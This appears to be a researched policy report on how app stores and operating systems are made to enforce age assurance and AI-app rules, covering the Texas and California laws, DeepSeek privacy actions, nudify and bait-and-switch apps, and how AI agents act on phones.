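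*Assigning Responsibility for Age Assurance*, a Georgetown University policy brief (Winecoff and Cooper, 2026), reports that supporters of moving age checks to app stores and operating systems describe the companies that run them as a chokepoint. One check at the store looks simpler than separate checks in nearly two million apps. The brief also attributes the change partly to sustained lobbying, most notably by Meta, which would otherwise have to do more of the checking itself.

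### Texas: an age check, then a parent's consent

Texas passed its App Store Accountability Act, also known as SB 2420, in 2025. It covers any website, app or service that distributes software to mobile devices in the state, however small. The Texas Legislature's *App Store Accountability Act* sets out this procedure:

1. When someone in Texas opens an account with an app store, the store verifies the person's age by a "commercially reasonable" method.
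2. The store puts the person in one of four bands: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
3. If the person is under 18, the store links the account to a parent's or guardian's account. It must verify that this person is an adult and has legal authority over the child.
4. The parent consents to each download and each purchase separately. The store may not accept one consent for several downloads.
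5. The store tells the app's developer which band the user is in and whether a parent has consented. This message is an age signal. The developer must check users against it and then delete the data.

Developers rate their own apps using the same four bands and explain each rating. They must also notify the store before making a significant change to an app's terms or privacy policy, such as one that adds advertising or materially alters what the app does. The store then has to ask parents for consent again.

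A store can face penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but it is not liable for a mistake about someone's age if it applied widely adopted industry standards consistently and in good faith. A developer may rely on the store's age signal. The store's protection from liability should make it less likely to refuse customers whose age is uncertain. However, the Act does not define a commercially reasonable method of checking age (Morrison Foerster, *Texas App Store Law Takes Effect After Fifth Circuit Stays Preliminary Injunction*, 2026), so a cautious store may ask for more proof than it needs.

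The Act ties the age check to opening an account. A teenager who already had an account with an adult's birth date could keep using it, at least until the store chose to check. The Act also doesn't cover laptops or stop a child from opening a website in the phone's built-in browser.

### Bookshop or shopping mall

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Apple, Google and Amazon, sued Texas in October 2025, as did the advocacy group Students Engaged in Advancing Texas. Robert Pitman, a federal district judge in Austin, blocked the Act on 23 December, nine days before it was due to take effect.

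Pitman's order (2025) compares the Act to a law that makes bookshops check every customer's age at the door. He applied strict scrutiny, under which a state must prove that a limit on speech is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. His main reason was that the Act treats apps differently according to their content. Without a parent's consent, a child could download an app from the College Board, which runs university entrance tests, but not one from a newspaper.

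Texas argued that apps can harm children's health. Pitman found no evidence that most apps do, and noted that the Act restricts dictionaries and weather apps in the same way as social media. The state could have targeted apps with demonstrably addictive features, or encouraged parents to use filters. He also found the rules on age ratings and "material" changes too vague, and thought stores might withdraw access broadly to avoid liability.

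The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit temporarily lifted his order on 28 May 2026 and suspended it for the length of the appeal on 4 June. The Fifth Circuit's *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas versus Ken Paxton* (2026) lists five likely errors:

- Pitman used the wrong test. Downloading an app is a commercial transaction even when the app is free, because users pay with their data. Texas therefore needs only a "reasonable fit" between its aim and its method.
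- The Act probably passes that easier test, since age checks and parental consent directly serve the state's interest in children's safety and privacy.
- The exceptions for emergency and college-test apps apply only to parental consent, so they do not define what the whole Act covers. A court could also strike them out and keep the rest.
- The terms are clear enough. A change is "material" if it could influence whether a parent lets the child keep using the app.
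- Pitman protected everyone from the Act, when he should at most have protected the people and companies that sued.

The appeals court has the better reading of the exceptions, which appear only in the section on consent and do not exempt anyone from the age check. Its view of free apps is more debatable because most online newspapers also collect data from readers, so the same reasoning could put much ordinary reading under the weaker test. Only two of the three judges adopted that view, because Judge Haynes joined the decision to suspend the order but not the explanation.

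The challengers then went to the Supreme Court, where Justice Alito turned them down on 6 July in two one-sentence orders, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law* (2026). He gave no reasons, so we can infer little from the refusal about how the Court would rule on the Act itself.

The Fifth Circuit heard the appeal on 4 August. Swift (2026), in *US appeals court mulls constitutionality of Texas app store law*, reports that the judges discussed whether an app store is more like a bookshop or a shopping mall and seemed to be considering sending the case back to Pitman. CCIA (2026) expects a full hearing in the district court to take months or years. Meanwhile, Texas can enforce the Act.

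The Fifth Circuit held in July that precedent now rules out a First Amendment challenge to age checks in a different Texas law, HB 18, which regulates social media. It still blocked the law's duty to monitor and filter content because that duty conflicted with federal law. The full court has since agreed to rehear the case, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Will Review Texas Content-Filtering Law Ruling*, so neither part is settled.

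Figures on how the Texas checks are working do not seem to be public yet. The useful ones would be how many adults could not prove their age, how many parents never answered a request, and how many children used another account. Morrison Foerster found that many companies had stopped preparing after Pitman's order and had to start again in June.

### California asks but does not check

California's Digital Age Assurance Act, AB 1043, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives the main job to the operating system, and it covers computers as well as phones. The state amended it in September 2026 through a second bill, AB 1856. GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) reproduces the final text, which works as follows:

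1. When someone sets up an account on a device, the operating system asks an adult user, or the parent of a younger one, for the main user's age or birth date.
2. The operating system converts the answer into one of four bands, the same ones that Texas uses.
3. A developer requests the band when the user downloads and opens its app.
4. The developer treats the band as the user's age when it applies other laws, unless it has "clear and convincing" information that the band is wrong.

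Nobody has to show a document, and no parent has to approve a download. The signal does not block anything by itself, but if another law bars children from a service, the developer can no longer claim that it didn't know the user was 13.

The system relies heavily on whoever sets up the device. If a parent enters the right birth date on a child's new phone, every app gets accurate age information, which is better than letting the child type a birth date into each one. But a 15-year-old who sets up the phone alone can enter a false date once and have the operating system pass it on.

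EFF accepts that the law does not require age verification but expects the penalties, up to $7,500 per affected child, to push companies to verify ages anyway. That could happen, but the law shields operating system providers, app stores and developers from liability for a wrong age signal if they make a good-faith effort. A company that asked for the user's age and passed on the answer would appear to be protected.

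The amendments also narrowed the law's reach. Earlier versions of AB 1856, which CalMatters (2026) published, would have extended the age signal to browsers and website operators. The legislature dropped that plan and exempted open-source operating systems, such as most versions of Linux, whose volunteer developers often have no account system for asking users' ages. EFF then withdrew its opposition to the amending bill, though it still considers the underlying law unconstitutional.

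### Other states and Congress

Utah, Louisiana and Alabama have chosen the Texas approach, with stores verifying ages and asking parents for consent.

| State | Key duties begin | Who can enforce them |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | In force since mid-2026 | Attorney general, and consumers through a general law on deceptive trade |
| Alabama | 1 January 2027 | Private lawsuits available |
| California | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general only |
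| Utah | 6 May 2027 | Private lawsuits only |
| Louisiana | 1 July 2027 | No private lawsuits |

CCIA sued Utah in February 2026. The state responded by removing its officials' power to enforce the law, and the two sides agreed to drop the case (Loeb & Loeb, 2026). A company that challenges a law before it takes effect normally sues the official who would enforce it, and Utah no longer had one. Parents of harmed children can still sue the stores. The app stores may now have to obey the law until such a lawsuit lets them challenge it in court.

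Utah also closed two of the gaps in the Texas model. Its amended law covers existing accounts and has wider provisions on pre-installed apps, according to Loeb & Loeb. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparing Enacted App Store Accountability Acts* finds that Alabama's law largely follows the amended Utah and Louisiana versions.

Senator Mike Lee and Representative John James introduced a federal App Store Accountability Act in May 2025 that would apply much the same model across the country.

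### How people get past age checks

The UK and Australia have more experience of evasion, although their rules apply to websites and social media rather than app stores.

Since 25 July 2025, sites that carry pornography have had to check the ages of UK visitors. Visitors can avoid the check by using a VPN with a server abroad. Proton VPN reported that UK sign-ups rose by more than 1,400 per cent within hours. Ofcom, the UK regulator, put daily users of VPN apps at about 650,000 before the checks, more than 1.4 million at the peak in mid-August, and about 900,000 in November. Roughly two-thirds of the increase had gone by November. The remaining 250,000 include adults, since many adults dislike showing a pornography site their face or passport.

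A VPN is less useful against an app store, because the store usually checks the country on the account rather than the connection's location. State laws could be easier to avoid, because Apple and Google run national stores and need some way to tell which customers are in Texas. If a store relied on the internet connection for this, a VPN could get around the check.

In July 2025, some users of the chat service Discord got past its age check by pointing the camera at a character from the video game *Death Stranding* during the face scan.

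Australia has required social media companies to keep under-16s from holding accounts since 10 December 2025, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. By mid-January the companies had deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator. Australia has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so many of them must have had several accounts. The total doesn't measure how many children opened new accounts or kept using ones the companies missed.

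Borrowing an account takes no technical skill. In an eSafety survey from before the ban, just over half of the 8- to 12-year-olds who used social media had done so through a parent's account. An age check on the account holder would have found an adult in each of these cases. California's law allows for this limit and creates no liability when someone other than the main user uses a shared device.

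Companies can estimate age from a face instead of asking for documents, but the estimates are least useful near the age limit. In tests on school students during Australia's technology trial, the software came within 18 months of the right age in about 85 per cent of cases, the broadcaster ABC reported. If the errors are normally distributed around the true age, their standard deviation is about 1.04 years. With a limit of 16, the software would then pass 32 per cent of children aged fifteen and a half and fail 32 per cent of those aged sixteen and a half.

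A company can raise the threshold and accept only faces that look at least 18. Under the same assumption, fewer than 1 per cent of the fifteen-and-a-half-year-olds would pass, but 93 per cent of the sixteen-and-a-half-year-olds would fail and need another proof of age. Better software reduces both errors, but with any given software, moving the threshold to reduce one error increases the other.

### Georgetown's division of the work

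Winecoff and Cooper divide an age rule into three jobs: assessing the user's age, signalling it to the app, and acting on it. They would hold app developers responsible for the result, because developers design the harmful features and can change them. A store can only allow or refuse a whole app, so it cannot turn off an endless feed while leaving family messaging on.

If legislators want a company below the app level to help with age checks, the brief recommends using the operating system. Operating systems already pass information to apps, and people can install many apps without using a store. The age signal should go only to apps that request it and have a legal duty to use it. Where possible, the system should use cryptographic methods that prove a person is over a certain age without revealing anything else, because even an age band can help identify someone when a company combines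 it with other data.

The brief would limit these duties to phones and tablets. Teenagers encounter most of the harmful design it addresses on smartphones, and 95 per cent of teenagers in the United States have access to one. Smartphones are also harder to tamper with than desktop computers, where preventing evasion would mean restricting what software everyone can run.

Its last recommendation concerns competition. Some proposals require app stores to check ages during phone setup, when rival stores may not yet be installed. Only Apple and Google could comply easily, which would strengthen their hold on app distribution.

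These recommendations cover safer default settings for children, and the brief leaves aside rules that deny access altogether. Turning off an AI agent's ability to spend money when the user is under 16 would fit this approach. A rule barring minors from capable agents altogether would have to address laptops, where many coding agents run.

### What an age signal could do about an agent

The Texas and California laws would treat the same agent differently depending on how a minor reaches it.

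| Route to the agent | Texas | California |
|---|---|---|
| Separate app from a phone's store | The store withholds it until a parent consents | The developer learns the user's age band |
| Feature inside a general app | A parent consents to the whole app | The developer learns the band and can turn off the feature |
| Website with no app | No check | No signal |
| Browser extension on a laptop | Outside the Act | Outside the law if the extension store sells nothing else |
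| Laptop program available only from its maker's site | Outside the Act | Probably outside the law |

Age limits are easiest to apply when the agent is a separate app. Texas's law can keep the app off a child's phone if the child's account information is accurate and the parent refuses consent. In California, the developer would know the user's age band, but another law would have to require the developer to refuse access.

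Most minors are more likely to encounter an agent inside a chat app they already use. A Texas parent who approved the app for homework might not know that it can also operate websites. If the developer added that ability later, the Act's rule on significant changes could require the parent's approval again, because the ability to act on a child's accounts could influence whether a parent keeps the app. But the duty applies to changes in the terms or privacy policy, so a provider that upgraded the model on its servers without changing either might not have to tell anyone.

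The Texas Act also requires consent for any purchase "in or using" an app. Read literally, that could include shoes that a child's agent buys from an online shop. The app store would have to obtain the consent, but it normally has no part in sales of physical goods and would not know about the purchase.

Websites are the largest gap. California's law covers a developer's own website when the user's account also works in the developer's app, so the company cannot disregard on its website an age signal it received through the app. A company that offers its agent only on the web gets no signal, and it is not allowed to request one unless a law requires it to, because the amended act forbids unnecessary requests. That rule protects privacy, but it also prevents a careful provider from using the signal voluntarily.

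Agents could also weaken age checks on other services. An agent that browses from its provider's servers does not pass on the age band stored on a child's phone. A website that checks the connection would trace it to a data centre, and if the agent logs in with a parent's account, the user would appear to be an adult. The agent's provider would be best placed to stop this, if it knew the user's age.

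The age signal carries no information about nationality, which would matter in June 2026, when the US government restricted two Claude models.

### Age rules for AI products

Legislators have so far worried more about children's conversations with AI than about what agents can do for children. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which offer users something like a relationship. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the user is talking to AI, suggest a break at least every three hours and take steps to prevent sexually explicit material. Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, in October 2025 because he feared it could amount to banning minors from using such products.

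Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the federal GUARD Act the same month. It would bar minors from AI companions and require chatbot providers to verify every user's age. The European Commission's Kids Act would restrict access to AI chatbots and other services by age, according to CCIA. Australia's regulator has threatened to act through app stores against AI services that do not check users' ages.

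AI companies have set their own age limits. Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be at least 18. OpenAI allows people to use ChatGPT from age 13 with a parent's permission. Character.AI, which offers conversations with invented characters, stopped open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025 after families sued it over harm to their children.

A birth date on a sign-up form is easy to fake, so OpenAI also estimates age from how people use ChatGPT. It applies under-18 settings to an account when it thinks the user is a minor, and an adult given those settings by mistake can verify their age with a selfie or identity document. This method works on the website as well as in the app and needs no signal from Apple or Google. It can also detect a child using a parent's account, if the child uses it often enough to change the account's usage pattern. But the provider has to analyse how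 everyone uses the service, while an operating system only has to ask for a birth date once.

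## AI apps: licences, privacy orders and hidden functions

Governments began using app stores against AI products in 2023, before any US state had asked a store to check ages. The early cases were about permits and privacy, and a store could deal with them by removing a named app. Later cases were about what an app does, which stores have found much harder to police.

### China's permit rule

At the start of August 2023, Apple removed many ChatGPT-like apps from its Chinese store, more than 100 according to press reports. China's new rules on public generative AI services were due to take effect on 15 August. Apple told the developer of one removed app, OpenCat, that the app was associated with ChatGPT, which lacked the permits needed to operate in China. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, so the removed apps came from other developers, many of whom sent users' questions to OpenAI's models.

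Apple only had to know which service was behind each app and whether that service had a permit, not how capable the app was or what people did with it. Lawful substitutes also arrived quickly. Baidu opened its Ernie Bot to the public on 31 August. Someone in China who specifically wanted OpenAI's models could still try a foreign App Store account and a VPN, though Apple had already removed hundreds of VPN apps from its Chinese store.

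### DeepSeek and privacy law

DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose free chatbot topped app store charts in January 2025. European and South Korean regulators objected that the company sent users' personal data to China without adequate legal protection, and they acted on this in three different ways.

| Country | Legal route | App in the stores | Website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Urgent order under EU data protection law, limiting the use of Italians' data | Gone by 29 January 2025, a day before the order | Still reachable at the time |
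| South Korea | Recommendation from the privacy regulator, which DeepSeek accepted | No new downloads from 15 February to 28 April 2025 | Stayed available |
| Germany | Notice to Apple and Google that the app was illegal content | Still available when the regulator announced the notice on 27 June 2025 | Not covered by the notice |

Italy's regulator had asked DeepSeek what data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator then issued its order to DeepSeek, rather than to Apple or Google. It was unclear at the time who had taken the app down.

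DeepSeek cooperated most with South Korea. It admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law, suspended downloads and revised its privacy policy. The regulator found that the company had sent users' data, including what they typed into the chatbot, abroad without their consent. Existing users kept the app throughout the suspension. Like KuCoin in India, DeepSeek had a realistic way to return to the store.

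In Germany, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app or make its data transfers lawful. When it did neither, she notified Apple and Google under the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets anyone report illegal content to a platform and requires the platform to decide promptly what to do. This avoided the difficulty of collecting a fine from a company in China. The notice did not bind Apple and Google, so they had to decide for themselves whether she was right, and neither appears to have announced a removal.

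None of these measures affected downloaded copies of R1, which DeepSeek had released with open weights. The full version needs server hardware, but companies outside China soon offered it from their own servers, and smaller versions run on an ordinary computer. This substitution was harmless, or even welcome, to a privacy regulator, because a person who runs the model at home sends no data to China, but it would have defeated a rule meant to keep people from using the model at all.

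### Australia's warning to the stores

From 9 March 2026 Australian codes required AI services to keep under-18s away from pornography and other harmful material, with the same maximum penalty as the country's social media age limit. Shortly before the deadline Reuters reviewed the 50 most popular text-based AI products. Gadget Hacks' *Australia Forces Apple to Block AI Apps Without Age Checks* relays the count:

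- Nine had introduced or announced age checks.
- Eleven had blanket content filters or planned to block all Australian users.
- Thirty had taken no apparent steps.

The eSafety Commissioner responded that she would use the full range of her powers, including against "gatekeeper services such as search engines and app stores". She was threatening to make Apple and Google refuse services that she could not easily reach herself.

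The count gives each product equal weight, which probably makes the gap look wider than it was for most users. ChatGPT, Claude and most other large chat assistants had acted, but Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had not. Reuters could also see only what was visible from outside. The eleven services that chose filters or a complete block clearly overblocked, since Australian adults lost lawful material or the whole service because of a rule about children.

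It is unclear whether eSafety has since pressed a store to drop an AI service. Apple had already begun blocking downloads of apps rated 18+ in Australia, Brazil and Singapore unless it could confirm that the customer was an adult. It also offers developers an age signal. The block works only if the app is rated correctly. Apple and Google base ratings on what developers tell them, and developers of some of the worst AI apps had obtained ratings suitable for children.

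### Nudify apps in plain sight

"Nudify" apps use AI to turn an ordinary photograph of a real person into a sexual image. Apple and Google both ban them, but the Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog group, searched for them in January 2026, and its report *Broken Promises* lists 55 in Google Play and 47 in Apple's store, with 38 in both. An analytics firm estimated that people had downloaded these apps 705 million times and spent $117 million in them. Apple said it removed 28 after receiving the list, and Google removed 31.

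In April the Tech Transparency Project searched Apple's and Google's app stores for seven terms, such as "undress" and "face swap", and tested the top ten results for each. *Dangerous by Design* reports that 18 of 46 Apple apps and 20 of 49 Google apps could undress a woman in a photo or put her in scanty clothing. In three of the Apple searches, the top result was an advertisement that Apple had sold for such an app. Across both stores, 31 of the apps were rated suitable for minors. Apple removed 15 apps and Google removed seven.

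Many of the apps are general image editors, so most of the 705 million downloads may have had nothing to do with nudity. The group also counted apps that would only put a woman in a bikini. The maker of Reface, a popular face-swapping app, said Google had investigated after the January report and found the app fully compliant. But the testers got fully nude images and pornographic videos from several apps with a one-sentence prompt, and a reviewer who had typed the same sentence would have got them too.

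Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) tested face-swap apps more systematically in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*. They collected 420 apps from a search for "face swap" and found 155 that let users combine any two images. In each of the 155, they tried to put a clothed person's face on a nude body, using four pairs of AI-generated images that varied by sex and skin tone.

| Result | Apple (85 apps) | Google (70 apps) |
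|---|---|---|
| Made all four nude images | 68 (80%) | 41 (59%) |
| Refused some | 7 (8%) | 9 (13%) |
| Refused all four | 10 (12%) | 20 (29%) |

No app's store description mentioned making nude images, so a reviewer who relied on descriptions would have missed this function. Testing with one pair of images would not have been enough either, because eight of the 16 apps that refused only some of the images failed only on people with dark skin. Daffalla and colleagues suggest that apps on Google Play did better because Google requires generative AI apps to block prohibited content, while Apple had no such specific rule.

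The 30 apps that rejected every image show that a filter is feasible. Requiring a filter would also block much less lawful activity than removing every app that could be misused, since people mostly use face swaps for jokes and costumes.

Stores have a financial reason to be slow to remove apps, because they take up to 30 per cent of what users pay inside an app. San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, based a legal case on this commission in letters he sent to Apple and Google about 13 apps in July 2026. US law generally protects platforms from liability for what others publish on them. Tsai (2026), in *San Francisco Demands Removal of Nudify Apps*, quotes the journalist Danny Bradbury, who explains that Chiu was trying to get around this protection by focusing on the payments. TechSpot reports that Chiu gave the companies 28 days to say how they would comply, and also asked them to stop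 processing the developers' payments and to check regularly for replacement apps.

Google removed all five of the Android apps. Apple removed three of its eight, began closing their developers' accounts, and told four other developers to fix violations or face removal, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps*.

### Apps that looked different at review

Apple gave a different explanation the next month, when it removed Kromix, an "AI image styler" that made pornographic images of real people. It said the app had added the prohibited features after review (Mendes, 2026, *Apple pulls AI ‘nudify’ app promoted in Meta ads*).

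A 2026 WIRED investigation then found concealment on a far larger scale, in a network of more than 400 connected domains and apps. Many claimed to offer something ordinary, such as language lessons or workout coaching, but under certain conditions these apps loaded a web page where users could turn uploaded photos into explicit images and videos, including scenes of rape. The network had been publishing apps for about a year, at times dozens a week, and customers could pay through Apple's and Google's payment systems. *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the findings at length.

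Each newly installed app contacted a server, which chose whether to show the ordinary version or the explicit one. A researcher who analysed the code found no complete list of the conditions for this choice, but one trigger for the explicit version seemed to be that the user had come from one of the network's ads on Meta's platforms. A reviewer who opened the app directly could therefore see a working language tutor.

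Apple removed 19 apps after the network was exposed, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network*. Dividing 19 by 400 would not give a success rate, because the 400 products in the network included websites and Android apps.

### Why review cannot settle the question

Code signing protects the app file that Apple approved, but not the server that the app contacts. An app that displays whatever its server sends can behave very differently without any change to that file, so a reviewer could read all of its code and still not know what it will do later. Many honest news, shopping and chat apps also work this way.

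Testing the app helps only if the reviewer's session resembles a customer's. If a server shows a prohibited function in a random 5 per cent of sessions, the chance that sixty independent tests all miss it is less than 5 per cent (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046), so a reviewer who runs that many will probably find it. But if the server shows the function only to people who arrive through an advertisement, no number of tests that start in the store will find it. The operator can also change the server after the test, so even a perfect test shows only how the app behaved that day.

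More testing can still make concealment harder. Google says it tests AI apps repeatedly after approval because generative features are "less predictable". In *Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, Aquino (2026), who runs trust and safety for Google Play, tells developers to give reviewers full access to every AI feature, including paid ones and those limited to certain countries. Full access would help reviewers check face-swap apps, since Daffalla and colleagues had to pay to reach the function in more than half of the unsafe ones. It would help much less if a developer gave reviewers a special account that worked differently from everyone else's.

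Advertising may be the best place to look for hidden functions, because an app that hides its purpose from the store still has to reveal it to customers. Google acts against apps that advertise nudification on any platform, even if the apps can't do it. A store could have investigators follow such ads as ordinary customers would, though developers might learn to recognise the investigators, as some counterfeiters did with test buyers.

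### The same problem with an honest agent

An AI agent can gain functions that app reviewers never saw, even if its provider didn't deceive them. A provider might submit a chat app that can read a calendar, and a month later let the model on its servers operate websites too. It is unclear whether Apple's rule on apps that run new code would apply, because the new code runs on the provider's servers. The provider might also turn the function on only for paying customers or in some countries.

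An agent is also harder to test than a face-swap app. Four pairs of images were enough to check whether a face-swap app could make nude pictures, but no short list of tasks would show everything an agent can do. It may behave differently when a user connects an email account, or succeed at a task only on the third attempt. A rule based on capability would require extensive tests of the model, repeated whenever the provider changed it, and app reviewers are badly placed to run them.

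Even an app's developer may not know what it can do. An app sold as "Uncensored AI", which the Tech Transparency Project tested in April, made topless images using xAI's Grok. Its developer in Tokyo said he'd had "no idea" that Grok could produce them, and then tightened the moderation settings. xAI's own Grok app refused the same kind of request in the group's tests that spring. An app's abilities thus depended on the developer's and model provider's settings, which a store can't see.

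When the server changes, the operating system still limits what an app can reach. But those limits don't affect an agent that opens a browser on its provider's servers and logs in to the user's accounts from there.

### Apple's rules of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 Apple changed its App Review Guidelines in three places:

- Guideline 1.2, on content that users create, now names nonconsensual intimate images and covers AI apps.
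- A new guideline, 2.5.19, deals with "bait-and-switch" apps, which behave one way during review and another way afterwards. Rechsteiner (2026), in *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes*, notes that developers can lose their membership of Apple's developer programme as well as the app.
- Apps that facilitate human trafficking or child exploitation are now barred from alternative distribution too, meaning the routes outside the App Store that Apple has to allow in some places.

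Apple presents most of this as a clarification of existing policy. In its announcement, it says pornographic apps had "long been prohibited", as had hidden features. Rijo (2026), in *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery*, found the guidelines more softly worded than the announcement. Apple says in the announcement that apps must "proactively prevent and remove" such images. Guideline 1.2 lists them among the "challenges" posed by these apps and asks for the usual safeguards, such as a filter and a way to report content. A developer who fails to provide these safeguards, or to fix a violation after notice, "may be considered" in breach of Apple's code of conduct.

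Michael Tsai, a Mac developer who has followed App Review for years, thinks Apple's stricter wording does not help it find nudify apps if they were already against the rules. He also argues that App Review can only punish bait-and-switch after the fact, not prevent it, while honest developers get stuck in the process. The network that WIRED exposed supports this, since it operated for about a year under rules that already banned everything it did. Tsai's assumption in July that San Francisco's 13 apps were open about their purpose, leaving reviewers no excuse, is less certain, because most were advertised as face-swapping tools and revealed their other functions only in use.

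In response to such criticism, Apple says it rejects many of these apps before anyone can download them, removes others when users report them, and holds developers responsible for filtering. It says it stopped more than 150,000 apps with safety problems last year and closed over 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse. These numbers show extensive enforcement but don't show how much got through.

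Punishment after the fact can still deter a developer with something to lose. By April 2026 Apple had reportedly threatened to remove Grok, which had caused an international scandal in January by editing photos on X to undress women and children. The app stayed in the store, and by spring it was refusing such requests in tests. Regulators on several continents were also investigating xAI, so Apple's threat was at most one reason for the change. An AI company with millions of subscribers would probably take a similar threat over its agent seriously. Removal is a weaker deterrent for a network that publishes dozens of disposable apps a week, because it can keep operating after losing 19 of them.

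Closing accounts can also hurt developers who have deceived nobody. Phillip Shoemaker, who once ran App Review, says in posts quoted by Tsai that only Apple's fraud team used to close accounts for dishonesty, and only for real fraud such as fake payments or manipulated ratings. Since about the middle of 2026, he says, App Review has been closing accounts for dishonesty itself, with no apparent oversight. He describes a photo app developer whose notice named no app, version, date or screenshot. Shoemaker sees only the cases that developers bring to him, so he cannot say how common this is. But a developer whose account is closed loses all its apps, and a suspicious reviewer could mistake a provider that legitimately improved an agent on its servers for one that hid the new function during review.

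## Agents on phones and computers: what Apple, Google and regulators allow

App reviewers cannot foresee everything an agent will do, but Apple and Google can still restrict agents on phones, because an agent needs the operating system's help to act in other apps and the two companies choose which agents get it. The European Commission has ordered Google to give rival AI services more of this help, and a bill in the US Senate would require large online platforms to admit agents whose providers register with the government.

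### How an agent acts in other apps

The most orderly method is for apps to declare what they can do. Apple's system for this is called App Intents. A developer lists the actions an app offers, such as sending a message, and the details each action needs. A request then works like this:

1. The user asks Siri to tell Anna that the train is late.
2. Siri picks the messaging app's "send message" action and fills in the recipient and the text.
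3. The operating system checks whether the action needs an unlocked phone or the user's confirmation.
4. The messaging app sends the message and reports the result.

An agent that relies on Apple's App Intents can take only the actions that an app's developers have made available. If a bank's app declares no action for transfers, the agent cannot transfer money. Requests also pass through Apple's software, so a rival assistant cannot call another app's actions directly. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Google has reserved Android's equivalent, App Functions, for its own assistants.

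Accessibility permissions are much broader. They exist for people who cannot use a screen in the usual way. On Android, an app with this permission can read the text in almost any other app and press its buttons. The user must turn the permission on in the phone's settings. Banking malware has exploited it for years. Google Play's policy now bars apps from using it to plan and carry out actions on their own, but the policy applies only to apps in Google's store. Apple offers third-party apps no comparable permission on the iPhone, though it does on the Mac.

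An agent can also control the screen as a person would. It takes a screenshot, the model works out where to tap, and the agent taps there and looks again. This works even if the app's developer has done nothing to support agents. Android's built-in version, Computer Control, opens the app in a separate virtual window, so the user can keep using the phone while the agent orders groceries, for example. Google has reserved Computer Control for its own services too.

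A browser agent clicks links and fills in forms on websites, often ones where the user has already logged in. It may be a browser extension, a whole browser such as Perplexity's Comet, or a browser that runs on the provider's servers.

| Route | What the system can permit | What it can log | What it can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared functions | Single actions, with confirmation if needed | Which agent called which action | One action or the whole agent |
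| Accessibility permission | Control of nearly the whole screen | When the permission is on and which app holds it | The whole permission |
| Built-in screen control | Control of other apps in a separate window | Which apps the agent opened and where it tapped | The agent's access to the feature |
| Browser on the device | The browser and its access to files, camera and so on | Which servers the browser contacts | The browser app |
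| Browser on the provider's servers | The chat app only | Almost nothing about the task | The chat app only |

The table lists what an operating system can do, but Apple and Google might not keep such logs. Declared functions would allow the most precise restriction. A government worried about agents spending money could have Apple and Google withhold payment actions from unlicensed agents while still letting them use calendars and messages. But the agent's provider could then move the task to a browser on its own servers.

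### Apple's rule against apps that change themselves

Apple's guideline 2.5.2 requires apps to be self-contained and bars them from downloading or running code that "introduces or changes features or functionality". The rule is older than today's agents. It protects app review, because approving an app would mean little if its code could change afterward.

In 2026 Apple used the rule against "vibe coding" apps, in which a user describes an app in ordinary language and an AI model writes it. MacRumors' *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps* (2026) relays a March report by the technology news site The Information that Apple had blocked updates to two of them, Replit and Vibecode. Replit displayed the apps it generated inside its own app, and Apple wanted them to open in an external browser. Apple's reviewers indicated that Vibecode would probably be approved if it stopped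 generating software for Apple devices.

The request to Replit fits the rule's purpose. The request to Vibecode is harder to justify on safety grounds, because an app made with it would normally have to pass App Review before reaching other people's iPhones. Apple also promotes its own programming tool, Xcode, which competes with these apps. Apple told MacRumors that it has no rule against vibe coding and that it had stayed in contact with the developer about the violations.

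A third company, Anything, tried to comply and failed. Its app had been in the store since November 2025, but Apple began blocking its updates in December. Its co-founder, Dhruv Amin, submitted a version that moved previews to a web browser, much as Apple had reportedly asked of Replit. Apple rejected that version and removed the app on 26 March, according to *Updates to Vibe Coding Apps Rejected From the App Store*, on Michael Tsai's blog. Replit got an update approved after four months, but Gadget Hacks notes that nobody has disclosed what it changed, so another developer would learn little from these cases about how to comply.

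Replit fell from first to third place among free developer tools in Apple's rankings and partly blamed the blocked updates. The delay did little to stop people from generating code, since they could use the same services on a laptop.

The Information, quoted by 9to5Mac, explained that some general-purpose agents write a small program on the spot to finish a task, which could also break the rule if the program runs inside an app that Apple has already approved.

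### Talks about an agent store

By May 2026 Apple was looking for a way to allow AI agent apps. MacRumors' *Apple Working on Plan to Allow AI Agent Apps* (2026) reported that the company was designing a system to keep agents within its privacy and security standards, but gave no details of how it would work.

On 6 December, Bloomberg's Mark Gurman reported that Apple had discussed an app store for agents. In one version, downloading an app would also install an agent from the same developer, just as some iPhone apps already come with an extension for Messages. *Apple Is Considering an App Store for iPhone AI Agents* (Quintet, 2026) notes that Apple has announced neither a store nor a date. Apple's more immediate plan is to let apps offer actions to a new version of Siri through App Intents, with submissions opening in the spring.

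A separate agent store would make it easier to restrict access. It would give officials a list of agents and, presumably, each one's permissions, whereas an agent inside a general chat app is hard to single out. It would also give Apple a say over agents that compete with its own business. Gurman estimates that the App Store brings Apple more than $20 billion a year and its search deal with Google roughly as much, and people who delegate tasks to an agent may need the App Store and Google search less. Apple is also developing its own agent, though Gurman does not expect it before late 2027.

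### What Google learns about sideloaded agents

Google's new identity check for Android developers verifies who made an app but does not review what the app does. A registered developer could still distribute from a website an agent that uses accessibility permissions in a way Google Play forbids.

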